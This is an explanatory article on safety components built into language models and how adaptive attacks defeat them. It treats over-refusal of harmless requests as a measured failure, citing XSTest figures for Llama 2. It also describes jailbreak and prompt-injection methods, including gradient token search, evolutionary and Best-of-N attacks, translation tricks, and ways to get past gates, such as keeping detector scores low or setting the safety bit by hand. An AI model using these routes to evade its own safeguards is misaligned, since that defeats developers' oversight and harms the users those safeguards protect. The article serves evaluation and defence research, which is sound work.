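# Safety mechanisms built into the architecture of language models, and how they hold up against adaptive attacks

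## What a safety mechanism inside the model is, and how attackers approach it

An architectural safety mechanism is a component that engineers add to a language model's forward computation, or a change they make to that computation, so that the model refuses or ignores certain inputs. The forward computation is the arithmetic that turns a text into a prediction of its next word. Most chat models have no such mechanism. They learned to refuse in training, and the same weights produce their refusals and everything else they write. Since at least 2024, several research groups have tried to build refusal, or distrust of outside text, into the architecture.

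These mechanisms are meant to stop two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets the model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or the output of a software tool, and the model follows them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intention the attack defeats, which is the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Some of the mechanisms below can help with only one of them.

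### One prompt on its way through a transformer

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "How can I kill a Python process?" as an example of a harmless request that sounds violent. Software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector (a long list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. At this point the vector for "kill" is the same one the word would get in a crime novel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares it to a basic definition without context.

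The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Each block adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector with everything added so far.

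Tokens exchange information through attention. Each attention head (Llama-3.3-70B has 64 per layer) computes a query vector for the current token, plus a key vector and a value vector for that token and every token before it. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in each key vector, and applies a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the value vectors. In symbols, the weights are a = softmax(qKᵀ/√d) and the output is aV.

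An attention head cannot use later tokens, so no information from "Python" reaches the hidden state of "kill". The hidden states of "process" and the question mark receive information from both words, so the harmless meaning can show up there. This is one reason designers of safety mechanisms care about which token's hidden state the mechanism reads.

After the last layer, another matrix converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces a refusal in the same way, as a series of likely tokens such as "I can't help with that". Anything that shifts the hidden states far enough can make those tokens unlikely.

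Hidden states encode much more than a prediction of the next word. A common working hypothesis, explained by Beckmann and Queloz, is that a model represents a property of its input as a direction in the space of hidden states. The further a vector points in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Refusal seems to work roughly this way. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing one direction from a model's activations suppresses refusals of harmful requests, while adding it causes refusals of harmless ones. Later work found whole families of directions that can control refusal, rather than a single one.

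If harm shows up as a direction in a model's hidden states, a very simple classifier can detect it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. A linear probe computes one dot product and compares it with a threshold, which adds little computation because the model has already produced the hidden states. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score a model's output as it streams, smoothing the score over successive tokens so that one odd token does not set off an alarm. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% as many as the 8-billion-parameter model they monitor.

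It is less clear what exactly such a probe detects. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests "only partly" detect anything beyond the words of the prompt. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. A threshold tuned on one dataset also failed to work on another.

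### Three places to put safety

Ordinary fine-tuning puts safety into the weights. Developers show the model good refusals, or pairs of better and worse answers, and adjust the weights until the better answers become more likely. The adjusted weights process every input, harmful or not. *CLEAR* (2026), which proposes one of the gates described below, argues that this causes over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and weakens reasoning.

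Much of this work uses an efficient form of fine-tuning that *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced. The method freezes the original weight matrix W and trains only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product adds a correction: h = Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner dimension of the product is 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a designer can fold BA into W, or keep it separate as a LoRA adapter and adjust its strength.

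Feng and colleagues describe safety knowledge as spread over billions of parameters, with no clear place from which to control it. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) found that refusal was more concentrated. In weight-transplant experiments on two model families, refusal transferred mostly with the feed-forward blocks, and layers 8 to 11 came up repeatedly. Both descriptions can be right, since even a few layers hold an enormous number of weights, and none of those weights is a variable that an operator could read or set. The paper offers this concentration as a plausible reason why alignment is so brittle, since changing a small part of the model can do most of the damage.

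The second option is a separate filter, a stand-alone detector that reads the input or the output. If it flags something, the user gets a boilerplate refusal. Filters are easy to deploy because the model needs no changes. The three open filters that Nasr and colleagues examined were all versions of BERT, an older and far smaller kind of language model, fine-tuned on known attacks and harmless prompts. A planted instruction phrased as a dull office rule contains very little that such a filter could detect.

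The remaining option is a dedicated component in the forward pass. A probe that reads hidden states is part of such a mechanism if its result changes what the later layers compute. If it only stops the output from outside, it is a filter. Feng and colleagues argue for coupling the safety judgment more tightly to generation because an attacker can bypass or remove a separate one. It is reasonable to hope that this helps, but placing a classifier between layers does not by itself make it harder to fool.

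### A bit, a gate and a label

The safety bit is a variable inside the model with two values, "help" and "refuse". Feng and colleagues place it halfway up a small Llama model. An added encoder reads the hidden states of the whole prompt in both directions, unlike normal attention, and sets the bit. The bit then influences the answer that the layers above generate. An operator can read the bit or set it by hand.

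A detector-triggered gate leaves the original model mostly unchanged until a detector flags harm. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), a linear probe scores the prompt, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the software adds a fixed multiple of the refusal direction at selected layers for the whole answer. *CLEAR* varies the strength of its intervention with the prompt. A small network computes a number g between 0 and 1 from the prompt's hidden states, and each adapted weight matrix W becomes W + gΔW, where ΔW is a LoRA adapter trained to produce refusals.

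A source label marks where each token came from, and the model's layers can use that information. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a learned vector for the token's role to its embedding, while *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all tokens that count as data. In *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each attention head learns how far to turn down tokens from each source. If a head would otherwise split its attention evenly between a trusted and an untrusted token, a gate of 0.1 on the untrusted token reduces its share to about 9% after the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

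### Deciding and acting

Each of these mechanisms has one part that makes the safety decision and another that carries it out, such as the encoder and the upper layers, or the probe and the refusal direction. There is some evidence that trained models already have a similar split. *Minionese* cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal and showed that they are separable. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represents the request as harmful but answers it anyway. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that amplifying the direction that best detects harm in their models does not control refusal, so they had to estimate a different one for the gate.

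An attacker can target either part. One way to beat the deciding part is to reword a harmful request until the detector scores it as harmless. The effect of that mistake depends on how the designers trained the rest. Feng and colleagues train the upper layers on two versions of each prompt, one with a helpful answer and the bit set to "help", the other with a refusal and the bit set to "refuse". Since the prompt is the same in both, the layers learn to follow the bit. This makes the switch reliable, but after a wrong "help" the attacker faces only whatever refusals the original model had. The same is true of *CLEAR*, where g near zero leaves the frozen model almost unchanged.

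*CLEAR* and Bosco and Srinivasan both compute the decision once, from the prompt, and keep it for the whole answer. Bosco and Srinivasan do this because the tokens that follow a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so a gate that kept checking would keep firing and push every answer towards refusal. But if a harmful prompt scores low, the mechanism can't correct the error later in that answer. A more sensitive detector would catch more of these prompts, but it would also refuse more harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process.

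To beat the acting part, the attacker lets the detector fire and looks for wording that makes the model comply anyway. The defender can push the model harder along the refusal direction, but too strong a push makes the text degenerate. It is unclear how much the acting part contributes, since Bosco and Srinivasan report that a canned refusal behind the same detector protects just as well as their gate.

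Someone who can edit the running model needs neither route, because they can switch the protection off by setting the bit to "help" by hand. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it requires access to the model's internals, so a deployed system would need access controls. A model whose weights anyone can download effectively has no such controls.

Source labels differ from the bit and the gate because the application supplies the decision. An email program can distinguish its developer's text from an incoming message, but a standard transformer discards this information. Zverev and colleagues point out that it has one embedding per token, so a word gets the same vector in an instruction as in a document, and the model has to infer from context which one it is processing. They compare this to protections elsewhere in computing that separate executable code from data and stop attacks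 in which a database runs text typed into a form.

When each token carries a label for its source, an attacker can't change that label through wording. Even if a web page is full of fake markers announcing a message from the user, every token in it is still labelled as outside data. The attacker can only target how the model acts on the label. That part is vulnerable because the model has to read the page to summarise it, so the page must have some influence on the model.

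Labels do not stop an ordinary jailbreak, because the harmful request comes from the user and carries the trusted label. In the design of Shilov and colleagues, if all tokens in an input share one label, every attention score shifts by the same amount, the softmax cancels the shift, and the model computes exactly what it would have computed without the gates. Labels also require someone to know which label each piece of text should get. Zverev and colleagues restrict their method to systems where the role of each piece of text is known in advance, and exclude general chatbots, which would have to work out the roles during the conversation. If a user pastes in a document and asks the assistant to carry out the steps in it, the request conflicts with the label, which is meant to stop the assistant from following instructions in the document.

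### What the attacker sees and knows

A threat model describes what the attacker can see and change, and what resources they have. Bosco and Srinivasan adopt one in which the attacker controls the prompt and can optimise it against the detector, but cannot alter the detector or the model's weights. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually controls less, perhaps a single tool result in the middle of a long conversation.

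An attacker with white-box access has the weights, can observe hidden states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change any number inside the model. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish two grades of black-box access, because some services return the probabilities of possible tokens along with the text and others return only the text. Probabilities help an attacker a lot, because they can show that a failed attempt came closer than earlier ones.

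Computer security conventionally assumes that the attacker knows the design of the defence, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. Designs leak, and in this field the designers publish them. A mechanism that works only until attackers read the paper has therefore shown little robustness. Knowing the design is different from having the weights, though. A black-box attacker may know that a probe sits at a certain layer and still be unable to read its score.

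Nasr and colleagues go further and assume ample computing power, because they consider a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day far less secure than a cipher. Shilov and colleagues instead report how much computation an attack needs to reach a given success rate, which treats increasing that amount as an achievement in itself. Such an increase may be what matters to a company facing casual misuse, though it would probably only delay a determined attacker.

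A static attack is a fixed set of prompts written without reference to the defence under test, often prompts that had worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence. The simplest adaptive attacks run a standard, unmodified optimiser against the defended model, which Nasr and colleagues consider too weak to support a claim of robustness. For the most thorough ones, researchers study the mechanism, work out where it is likely to fail and redesign the attack around that weakness.

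### Four ways to search

Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that most adaptive attacks follow. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them against the defended model, selects the most promising, and updates the method for proposing new ones. The four families of attack differ in who or what proposes the inputs.

Gradient-guided token search needs white-box access. The historical example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It appends a short string of tokens to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make a compliant answer more probable. At each step, the algorithm uses gradients to find candidate replacements for each position, tests a batch of them and keeps the best one. The resulting string often looks like gibberish. According to Nasr and colleagues, a standard run for a 20-token string takes 500 steps of 512 queries each,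 or about 256,000 queries.

GCG's main weakness is that it uses gradients to choose tokens. A gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but text can only change by whole tokens, so the replacements chosen this way are often wrong. Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks unreliable in 2025 and preferred methods that work on text directly. Attack algorithms have since improved. Shilov and colleagues started from a recent white-box attack and had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, revise it against their own defence over 50 rounds. Much of the labour of tailoring an attack can now be automated.

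In reinforcement learning, the proposer is a language model whose weights change during the attack. Successful attempts earn a reward, and training makes similar attempts more likely. The method needs only the target's outputs. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, with the target's response and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions per case. An attacker model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from, so a low final success rate may reflect the attacker's failure to learn as much as the strength of the defence.

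Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate attacks. A language model writes variations on earlier attempts, a second model comments on them and scores them, and the better ones go back into the pool. This method, too, can work from outputs alone, but it can also use any other information the system exposes. When attacking filters separate from the model, Nasr and colleagues fed the detector's confidence score back into the search.

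In human red-teaming, people try to break the system by hand, reading its responses and changing their approach. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which contestants could watch the model's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text. On a subset of scenarios where both methods were tried, the participants collectively succeeded every time, and the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one algorithm, which relied on the language models of 2025.

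Knowing the design changes what an attacker searches for. The safety bit, for example, flips when an internal score crosses zero. It has no useful gradient, because a small change to the prompt almost always leaves it unchanged. An attacker who has read the paper can target the underlying score, which varies smoothly, while one who treats the model as a sealed unit could easily conclude that gradient search does not work. Against a gate, the informed attacker would look for a prompt that keeps the detector's score low and still gets a harmful answer. These goals can conflict, because wording innocent enough to pass the detector may no longer ask for anything harmful. A source label has no detector score to lower, so the attacker can devote the whole search to making the untrusted text persuasive.

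## Studies of the measure: what an attack success rate says

An attack success rate (ASR) is a percentage that different studies compute in different ways. Researchers start with a list of harmful requests, called behaviours. An attack turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, and the defended model answers each prompt once or many times. A judge, which can be a person, a list of keywords or another language model, scores the answers. A threshold separates the scores into successes and failures.

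Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the attack success rate as the share of attack prompts that elicit the target behaviour, with one answer per prompt. Many other studies allow several attempts and count a behaviour as broken if any of them succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this second rate measures the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers can raise it by allowing more attempts, without improving the attack.

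### The benchmarks

HarmBench has 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. Of the text behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a passage of context that makes the request more specific. The topics include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 behaviours for testing and ask developers not to tune on them. They also standardise settings that earlier papers had left open. The number of tokens the model generates could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older keyword-based scoring, so HarmBench sets it at 512.

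HarmBench uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. This makes results reproducible, but a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still comply on the fifth try if it samples its tokens, as chat services usually do.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for the opposite failure, over-refusal. It contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as questions about killing a Python process, gutting a fish or building a weapon in Minecraft. Another 200 prompts are unsafe, and most differ from a safe one by a small edit ("kill a person"). They are included to identify models that comply with everything. The researchers distinguished by hand between full refusals and partial ones, in which the model objects and then answers anyway.

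AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure prompt injection in agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a browser. AgentDojo runs attacks and defences in simulated environments where the agent is doing a task for a user. InjecAgent gives the agent a tool result containing a planted instruction and checks whether the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. An action is usually easier to score than a piece of text, but the score still depends on how success is defined. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) cites WASP, a benchmark for web agents that distinguishes diverting the agent from completing the attacker's whole plan.

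### Three judges and eight attacks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), with the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. A fine-tuned classifier gives each answer a risk score, and anything above 0.5 counts. In the third procedure, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, follows the grading instructions of an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

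z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with 3 on both scales gets exactly 0.5, which is not enough. One more point on either scale makes it a success.

One of the attacks translates the request into languages with little training data and translates the answer back. Across the three models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) under the classifier and 4 (2.7%) under the Qwen3 judge. Depending on the measure, it was the best or the worst of the eight attacks. When the researchers read Vicuna's answers, they found that 31 of 50 only restated the request in English, probably because the model treated the prompt as a translation task. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase, even though they give no help.

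The Qwen3 judge isn't stricter on every attack. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction scored 37.3% under the Qwen3 judge and zero under the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for individual answers, so they can't say which judge was wrong there. The two procedures also chose differently among several answers to the same request, which accounts for an unknown part of the disagreement.

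### Checking the judges against people

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. People agreed with 83.5% of the flags from HarmBench's classifier (its precision), and the classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful answers (its recall). Three chat models acting as judges had similar or better precision (81% to 94%), but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of reported to true successes, so the classifier would overstate the number of successes by about 17%, while the chat model with the lowest recall would report only about 7% of the true number.

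The HarmBench classifier had an advantage in that comparison because the answers came from its own validation set. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) applied it and another judge, Granite Guardian, to 12 million answers from a small Qwen model under attack. Granite flagged 4.4% of the answers, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit of 500 answers from a related run, 14% of Granite's flags were correct, compared with 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. But the HarmBench classifier caught 30% of the harmful answers that at least one of the two judges had flagged.

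Even that 30% is probably too high. Of 96 audited answers that both judges had passed, 3 were harmful. Both judges passed 3.8 million answers in that run, so at the same rate they would have missed about four times as many harmful answers as they caught. Three answers are weak evidence for such a large number, but a recall of 97% clearly didn't hold under these conditions.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 6,642 human-labelled answers that four models gave under five kinds of attack. On a balanced subset, four automatic judges were on average only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that a different automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals that make up most of a typical test, so the result applies to hard cases, and the judges should be more accurate over a whole test.

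Judge errors would matter less if they affected every system equally. Chouldechova and colleagues show why they often don't. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, then the expected result is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems each have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, which gives a measured ASR of 60%.

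An architectural mechanism could easily create a difference like this, because it changes how the model writes. Few judges have been validated on the degenerate text that an overly strong gate produces. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test defences, but it warns that one well-known method trains models to output gibberish for harmful requests, which may make judges even less accurate. An attack optimised against a judge can also learn to fool it, as happened in the study of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues.

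### Systems that look safer under attack

Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, both as written and after applying published jailbreak techniques. The results cover eleven attacks, each using a single prompt that did not adapt to the model's replies. Under attack, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For violent crimes it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so nearly perfect refusal of plain requests was a poor guide to behavior under attack.

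Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The models may have failed to understand the transformed prompts, the judge may have failed to decode obfuscated answers, or the models may have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused because of it. Recognising jailbreaks might be real protection, but a model that does this may also refuse harmless requests in the same format. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Readers of ASR tables may therefore credit a defence when an attack failed because it confused the model.

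When the researchers checked the benchmark's judge against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates cannot apply to the benchmark as a whole. By the formula above, a judge with these error rates would report an ASR of at least 37.9% for any system, even a perfectly safe one, which is twice the rate it reported under attack. The rates probably don't carry over because the labelled answers all came from jailbreak attempts, while the full benchmark contains many plain refusals that are easier to judge. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the published results. If the judge's error rates differ between plain and transformed prompts, the difference could account for some of the 7.57-point rise or hide a larger one.

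The 18.65% is also an average over attacks. Role-play and template attacks reached 35.7%, while encoding tricks and several other types stayed between 12% and 15%. A real attacker can do better than the average by trying techniques until one works.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

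1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. With 1,000 attempts it is over 99%. A defence that stops 99.5% of attempts may therefore provide little protection against an attacker who can automate hundreds of attempts.

Comparisons between attacks can be meaningless when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine an earlier paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-guided token search. The paper counted the best of 392 answers per request for its own method, but only one answer for GCG. Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking on Vicuna by changing the budget. An attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with five parallel searches, against 32% for the layered-fiction attack with a single answer. With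 one search for the rewriting attack and five answers for the fiction attack, the scores were 16% and 66%. The exact scores don't mean much, because these are single runs on 50 requests and the change affected the structure of the rewriting search as well as its length, but the ranking clearly depended on the set-up.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and these errors are independent, then 50 attempts per request produce an ASR of 39.5% even if no attack succeeds. This is close to the figure in the example above, where the successes were real.

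Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, without a jailbreak. The ASR had been 0% on a single try under all three scoring procedures. After 100 tries, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. An informal reading of the answers gave about 42%. Llama 2 is an old model, but any attack that uses 100 attempts should have to do better than 100 attempts with the plain request.

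The simple formula is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed. Some requests are much harder than others. Suppose the average success rate is 0.5% because attempts succeed 5% of the time on one request in ten and never on the rest. Then 100 attempts per request will succeed at least once on about 10% of the requests, rather than the 39% the formula gives.

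Attempts at the same request are related too. Biroli studies Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many randomly altered copies of a request and samples answers to them. Some copies happen to work much better than others, so if one answer to a copy is a refusal, the next answer to the same copy probably will be as well. With N copies and M answers to each, the chance of breaking a given request is

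1 − (average of (1 − p)^M)^N,

where p is the success rate of a particular copy and the average runs over copies. The ASR is the mean of this quantity over all requests. For the same total number of answers, new copies do at least as well as repeated answers to old ones. In an adaptive attack the dependence can work in the attacker's favour, because each attempt draws on what earlier ones revealed and p may rise along the way.

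Biroli ran 10,000 altered copies of each request on two small Qwen models and did not find the power law that earlier work had reported for Best-of-N, in which every doubling of N cuts the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. A constant factor would let a developer test 100 attempts and extrapolate to 10,000. On the smaller model, with Granite as the judge, a doubling removed about 7% of the unbroken requests at the start and more than three quarters of them after several hundred attempts. A statistical model with five fitted parameters, which allows for differences between requests and between copies, predicted the results at 10,000 from data up to 100 with less than half the error of an earlier method. Biroli does not apply it to attacks that learn from earlier attempts, so there is still no comparable way to extrapolate an adaptive attack.

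### Why over-refusal belongs beside the ASR

A useless system can have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Examples include a model that refuses everything, a model whose safety bit is stuck on "refuse", and, when the attacks are instructions planted in tool output, an agent that ignores all tool output.

Over-refusal can be severe. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Removing the system prompt reduced these figures to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4, as of 2023, fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and all but one of the 200 unsafe ones, so a model could refuse plainly harmful requests without over-refusing as often as Llama 2.

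A detector's threshold affects both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate. If the two rates are measured at different thresholds, they describe two different systems, and a developer might not deploy either one.

XSTest is a fairly weak check on its own. Its safe prompts are 250 single English sentences, so each one changes the score by 0.4 percentage points, and developers have been able to train on them since 2023. A model that does well on them may still refuse a long question from a nurse or a security engineer. For agents, the corresponding check is whether the agent still completes the user's task, with and without an attack.

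### What a robustness claim should report

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both publish recommendations for reporting. A claim that followed most of them might read like this, with invented numbers:

> On 200 HarmBench behaviours, an attacker who had the weights and knew the design got at least one harmful answer for 12% of behaviours within 500 attempts each, and for 3% within 10. Without the defence, the same attack worked for 90%. Sending the unchanged request to the defended model 500 times worked for 2%. People who read 300 of the defended model's answers agreed with 85% of those the judge had marked as successful attacks and 97% of those it had marked as failed. At the threshold used in the attack tests, the defended model refused 5% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 4% without the defence.

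The human check of the judge must use answers from the defended model, since the judge's accuracy on other models may not carry over. The judge that produces the final score should also differ from any judge that guided the attack. The number of attempts doesn't fully measure an attack's effort, because a gradient search may do a lot of computation between answers, so the claim should also state the computing budget.

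Finally, the claim needs a margin of error, ideally from repeated runs of the whole attack. Even if an attack fails on every request in a random sample of 50, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

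## Fixed-prompt tests of a discrete safety bit

Safe Transformer, which Feng and colleagues published in March 2026, adds a safety bit to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The model has about one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. In the designers' tests, the original model gave harmful answers to attack prompts about 24% of the time, and Safe Transformer did so about 2% of the time. All the prompts came from a fixed, published set, so the tests measure how the model handles familiar wording.

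### From the prompt to the bit

The lower half of the model processes the prompt as usual. The hidden states then enter the added encoder, which reads in both directions, so its vector for "kill" can include information from "Python". A small feed-forward network turns each token's vector into a short list of numbers. The first number, z₀, is the safety logit. The others determine the unsupervised bits, u, which have no labels in the training data.

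The safety bit is

s = 1[z₀ > 0],

which means 1 ("help") if the logit is positive and 0 ("refuse") otherwise. Every token has its own logit, so the designers need a rule for getting a single bit from a whole prompt. They tried using the last token's logit alone and averaging the logits of all the tokens. In both versions, the software computes the bit once, copies it to every position and keeps it for the whole answer.

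A read-out network turns the bits into vectors, r, and a cross-attention block passes them to the upper layers. In cross-attention, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another:

h′ = Attention(queries from h, keys and values from r).

Here h stands for the hidden states from the lower half of the model, and the upper layers continue from h′.

Feng and colleagues call this arrangement an information bottleneck, but their results cast doubt on their abstract's claim that u encodes the semantic content of the answer. The software draws u at random when the model generates an answer, so u can't contain any information about the prompt. With s fixed at 1, ten random draws produced nine different answers to a request for health tips and six to a question about photosynthesis, but only one to "What is the capital of France?" The random bits change the wording, and the question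 must reach the upper layers through h.

A real bottleneck would limit what an attacker could pass to the upper layers. Feng and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck stops prompts from hijacking the model's reasoning, but the results would look the same if the encoder simply set the bit to "refuse" for those prompts.

The design builds mainly on two earlier models. VQ-VAE (van den Oord et al., 2017) compresses an input into entries from a learned list of codes. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025), the more direct influence, gives the example of a model trained to write film reviews. An ordinary transformer only generates the next word, so it never explicitly sets whether a review will be positive. Fleuret's model can draw a random bit at the start and generate a review to match.

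Fleuret's Free Transformer draws 16 random bits per token and injects them at the middle layer. During training, an encoder chooses bits that fit the whole text. The Free Transformer adds the bits' vectors to the hidden states that serve as keys and values, whereas Safe Transformer, by Feng and colleagues, builds its keys and values from the bits alone. Safe Transformer also gives one bit a fixed meaning and uses the encoder to set it whenever the model answers a prompt.

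### Training the detector, then the switch

In the first stage, Feng and colleagues froze the original model and trained the encoder to classify prompts. They used 36,000 prompts without answers. Half were ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca-GPT4, labelled safe. The other half came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and had each drawn at least one unsafe answer from some model. The training loss has two parts:

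L₁ = L_supervised + L_KL.

The supervised part penalises wrong classifications. For a label y of 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe), its standard form is −[y log σ(z₀) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z₀))], where σ converts the logit into a probability. The second part keeps the unsupervised bits close to random. If a bit has probability q of being 1, the penalty is

log 2 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q),

which is zero when q is one half and grows as the bit becomes predictable. Fleuret's experiments show why such a penalty is useful. When a small Free Transformer could put too much information into its code, the encoder copied the entire text into it, and the model then generated badly from random bits. In Safe Transformer's first stage, however, nothing rewards u for carrying any content at all. The penalty should therefore push it towards pure noise, which fits the answers about photosynthesis and France.

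The encoder separated safe from unsafe held-out prompts almost perfectly, with average logits of 17.0 and −14.3 respectively. Taken literally, a logit of 17 means odds of about 24 million to one that a prompt is safe. But the held-out prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, so an encoder that had only learned to tell the datasets apart would have done just as well. The labels are also crude, since a harmless prompt counts as unsafe if a model once answered it badly.

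In the second stage, the designers froze the encoder and trained the read-out network, along with LoRA adapters on the attention blocks of the upper layers. The paired examples came from 9,000 Alpaca-GPT4 prompts, each with a helpful answer (s = 1) and a refusal (s = 0) drawn at random from twelve stock sentences. The loss is ordinary next-word prediction on the answer:

L₂ = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, s),

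where x is the prompt and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. The designers set s from the label, so training doesn't have to push a gradient through the jump at z₀ = 0.

The loss shows why identical prompts force the upper layers to use the bit. Suppose the model ignored s and gave the refusal a probability p. Half of its training examples for that prompt are refusals and half are helpful answers, so its average loss on the choice between them would be

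−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p).

The lowest value is log 2 (about 0.69), at p = ½. A model that follows the bit can bring this loss close to zero. If the designers had instead paired refusals with harmful prompts and helpful answers with harmless ones, the model could have learned to choose between them from the prompt alone, and setting the bit by hand might have had no effect.

The trained model responded reliably to the safety bit, at least on plain prompts. With s set to 0 by hand, it refused all 450 XSTest prompts, even though every refusal in the second stage of training was a response to a harmless prompt. With s set to 1, it answered 238 of the 250 safe prompts and refused 78 of the 200 unsafe ones, close to the original model's 237 and 84. The mechanism's protection therefore depends almost entirely on the encoder.

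### Five thousand attack prompts

For the attacks, Feng and colleagues used a benchmark that Bhardwaj and Poria introduced in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (2023) and later extended. It has three sets of harmful requests: AdversarialQA (500), DangerousQA (200) and CatQA (550). Each request goes into four templates, which makes 5,000 prompts. DeCLaRe Lab (2023), the research group behind the benchmark, publishes the templates as text files with a slot for the request, and its scripts use GPT-4 as the judge.

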